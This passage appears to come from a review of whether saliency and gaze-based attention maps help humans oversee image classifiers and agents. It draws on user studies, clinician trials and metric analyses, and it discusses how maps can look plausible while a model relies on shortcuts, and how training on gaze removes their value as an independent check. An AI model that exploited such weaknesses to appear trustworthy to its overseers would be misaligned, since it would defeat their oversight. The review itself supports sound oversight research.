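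Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three explanations. The first was a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The others were scores for how much named concepts affected the answer, and a list of the most influential training images. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Everyone then rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings:

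| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The saliency maps may have made people more cautious. People who saw them gave the shortcut model a median rating one point below the normal model's, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model at least as highly as the normal one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so people who saw the maps were undecided about a model they should have rejected. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the shortcut models conclusively, and that only the concept scores led warned people to do so.

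Their measurements of the maps suggest one reason. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only a planted tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog classifiers, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not, so a highlighted tag was very weak evidence that the model was using it. When the cue was a blurred background, all the saliency methods did poorly at revealing it.

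*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. It proposes a score for comparing how well methods do this. Even if a method scores well, a person looking at its maps might not notice the shortcut.

Maps do sometimes reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model learned to rely on a marker in one corner of the image. Its Grad-CAM map peaked in that corner in every image with the marker and in 92% of images without it. A person would probably notice that a bright spot over an empty corner was odd. A plain gradient map would have helped less, because it peaked there in only 56% of the images without the marker.

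Another test of a map is whether it helps people predict what the model will do. In experiments reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, so people who named the animal predicted its answers badly. People made worse predictions with explanations that contained no useful information about the classifier than with no explanation. This is a risk for human-like maps too. If a map highlights what a person would look at, regardless of what the model uses, people may expect the model to answer as a person would.

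### Trust ratings

People can trust a less accurate model more when its saliency maps look better. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated 60 saliency maps. The maps came from an ordinary classifier, one trained to resist misleading changes to images, and one that also smoothed its internal features. Average agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary classifier, 3.08 for the resistant one and 3.14 for the smoothed one.

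Yet on CIFAR-10, one of the study's two sets of pictures, the ordinary classifier was right 90.9% of the time and the smoothed one 80.8%. The smoothed classifier was more reliable on deliberately altered pictures, where it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary one. But the participants were judging the maps, and some praised the smoothed classifier's maps for matching the object better. Their ratings measure how plausible the maps looked and don't show whether participants could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

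Research with clinicians has also concentrated on trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies with a median of ten clinicians. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly measured whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Explanations helped in two of these, did harm in two, had mixed results in one and had no effect in one.

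In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of all the explanations they tried. One surgeon complained that the map showed where the system was looking but not how confident it was. Another said the map mostly highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries rather than the areas next to them, which are the most dangerous in surgery.

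### When the model is wrong

People often follow a computer's advice even when they would have answered correctly without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

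That experiment used no maps. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. This contradicts the hope among supporters of maps that seeing the model's attention in the wrong place would make people more cautious.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with a model that performed poorly on hospital images and was right about only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations. Each participant received three examinations and gave an opinion of each image before seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, then the model's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong and when students were looking at images with an abnormality. So forming an opinion first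 was not enough to make the feedback useful when the model was wrong. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study, so they seem to have noticed that it was unreliable.

Heatmaps can mislead people even when they find them hard to understand. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 physicians and medical students eight kinds of explanation, each with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, even though participants found them harder to understand than a diagnosis with no explanation (2.73 versus 3.24 out of 5). The explanation they understood best, a box around the abnormality with a written report, still led to false diagnoses 32% of the time and partly false ones 20% of the time. Each explanation was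 tested with only one wrong diagnosis, so some of the differences may come from how hard each case was.

The review of 51 studies found the same pattern in several studies with mixed results. Explanations improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. Average accuracy can hide this. If a model is right 90% of the time, a map that makes people follow the model more often will usually raise their average accuracy, while making them less accurate when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer is needed.

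### Studies in which maps helped

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, always first without maps and then with Grad-CAM maps. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Some of this improvement may come from seeing the images a second time. The maps also usually peaked on the lesion, so the study shows little about how the radiologists would have handled a misleading map.

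In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could inspect the concepts behind a model's answer were right 75% of the time, and those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time. The sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09 on a one-tailed test). In a separate study of lay people, the researchers saw signs that participants trusted the model too much.

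When AI assistance that includes attention maps improves clinicians' performance, the maps may not be the cause. The review of clinician studies reports that neurosurgical diagnosis improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps, but the AI's answer alone could have produced such a gain. The review also describes emergency physicians who did not change their diagnoses when given AI predictions with heatmaps during real clinical work.

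*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* more usefully compared clinicians who saw only the AI's prediction with clinicians who also saw explanations. For one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, the AI was right and the group with explanations improved more. An expert thought the map had drawn attention to the slant of the eyes, a typical sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this photograph because the groups differed greatly on it, so it illustrates how a map can help but not how often.

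### Training on the measure used for checking

When an agent has been trained to match expert gaze, a good match also no longer gives an overseer separate evidence that the agent makes its decisions for the right reasons. GABRIL trains a network's activation map to match expert gaze, then displays the same map to explain what the agent is attending to. The overlap score in the March 2026 robot study has the same weakness, because the researchers calculated it from the attention weights they had trained to match gaze.

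Gaze training can make a human-like attention map less useful to an overseer. Suppose, for illustration, that without gaze training, 80% of sound agents and 20% of agents that rely on a shortcut have human-like maps. Seeing a human-like map then multiplies the odds that an agent is sound by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Now suppose gaze training gives 95% of each kind of agent a human-like map. The ratio becomes 0.95/0.95, or 1, so seeing the map does not change the odds.

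Gaze training may also make agents less likely to rely on shortcuts, as GABRIL's scores in the games with a misleading label suggest. An overseer could then have more confidence in an agent before looking at its map. The maps add nothing to the evidence from the scores, and Knights showed that a network's maps can become more human-like without the network becoming more accurate. Developers can also make maps look right without changing a model's decisions.

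A mismatch can still be useful after gaze training. If a gaze-trained driving agent's attention map leaves out a pedestrian in a new scene, the training has not carried over to that scene, and someone should check whether the agent responds to the pedestrian.

### Keeping one kind of map out of training

One remedy is to train an agent with one kind of map and check it with another. For example, developers could train its activation map to match human gaze, then blur parts of the image and measure how its actions change. Neither the GABRIL paper nor the March study reported such a check.

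In the X-ray tests by Viviano and colleagues, networks trained with GradMask scored best or joint best on all three kinds of map but diagnosed pneumonia no better than guessing. So a second kind of map can also look right when a network performs badly.

Disagreement between two maps isn't necessarily a warning either. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks without using maps, and their three saliency methods still often disagreed. For the convolutional network, they measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. On this measure, the correlation between Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that hides patches of the image, was at most 0.45. They suggest that disagreement between methods might help identify errors, but they did not test this.

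Developers also have to avoid using the second map at any point in development. If they train 20 agents and keep the one whose blurring map looks most human, they have selected for that map too, and it becomes less useful as a check.

### Altering the input

Changing a suspected cue gives more direct evidence than any map. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to confirm which of their models relied on a shortcut. If j is the answer that accompanied the cue in training, the model's score is

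P(answer is j with the cue added | answer is not j without it)

A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every possible answer. In a simpler demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the shortcut model's accuracy fell from 98% to 63% when the marker was missing, while the accuracy of a model trained without the marker barely changed.

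Researchers have tried this on agents as well as classifiers. Atrey and colleagues moved objects in Atari games, and Beylier and colleagues recoloured them. The main limitation is that someone has to suspect the right cue. A map may suggest one, but in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who had maps but no warning about shortcuts did not conclusively reject the models that relied on them.

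Expert gaze could help people oversee an agent without any map of the agent's attention. An overseer could alter things that experts never look at and see whether the agent's actions change. If they do, the agent depends on something the experts either ignored or attended to without looking at directly, and a person can work out which. The blurring test on the robot controller π0.5 was similar, but it divided the scene into relevant and irrelevant parts without using gaze.

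### Choosing cases for review

People can't check every decision an agent makes, so a mismatch with expert gaze might be most useful for choosing which decisions to review. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents. Guo and colleagues found mixed results just before agents lost a life, which suggests that a single rule for flagging decisions would miss many failures.

The closest test comes from Chapagai and colleagues, who used the outline of the chest instead of gaze. Their results show what would happen if a person reviewed half of the convolutional network's positive findings and accepted the rest. The table gives the share of accepted findings that would be false:

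| How the overseer chooses findings to review | Hanoi hospitals | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| No review, all findings accepted | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Maps least concentrated on the chest | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Lowest model confidence | 42.1% | – |

In Hanoi, using the map to choose which findings to accept worked better than accepting all of them, but worse than using the model's confidence. At the NIH, where the network was trained, choosing by the map left a slightly higher share of false findings than accepting them all.

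The map was more useful for diseases the network had missed. When the researchers refitted their error detector with labelled cases from each outside hospital, adding the map improved its AUC for missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and site. A missed disease was more likely when the map was more concentrated on the chest, which is the opposite of what an overseer might expect. Using the maps this way requires correctly labelled cases from the place where the system will run, and Chapagai and colleagues think those cases would be better used to adjust the network's thresholds and confidence scores.

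A reviewer can also draw the wrong conclusion from a mismatch. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant tumour that all eight readers first judged benign but the model identified correctly. Seven of the readers thought the model's heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and only one senior reader changed the diagnosis to malignant.

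Researchers could test whether expert gaze helps people oversee agents by giving reviewers three equally sized sets of an agent's recorded decisions. One set would contain the decisions where the agent's attention differed most from expert gaze, another would contain those where the agent was most uncertain, and the third would be chosen at random. The researchers could then count how many errors the reviewers caught in each set and how many correct decisions they overturned.
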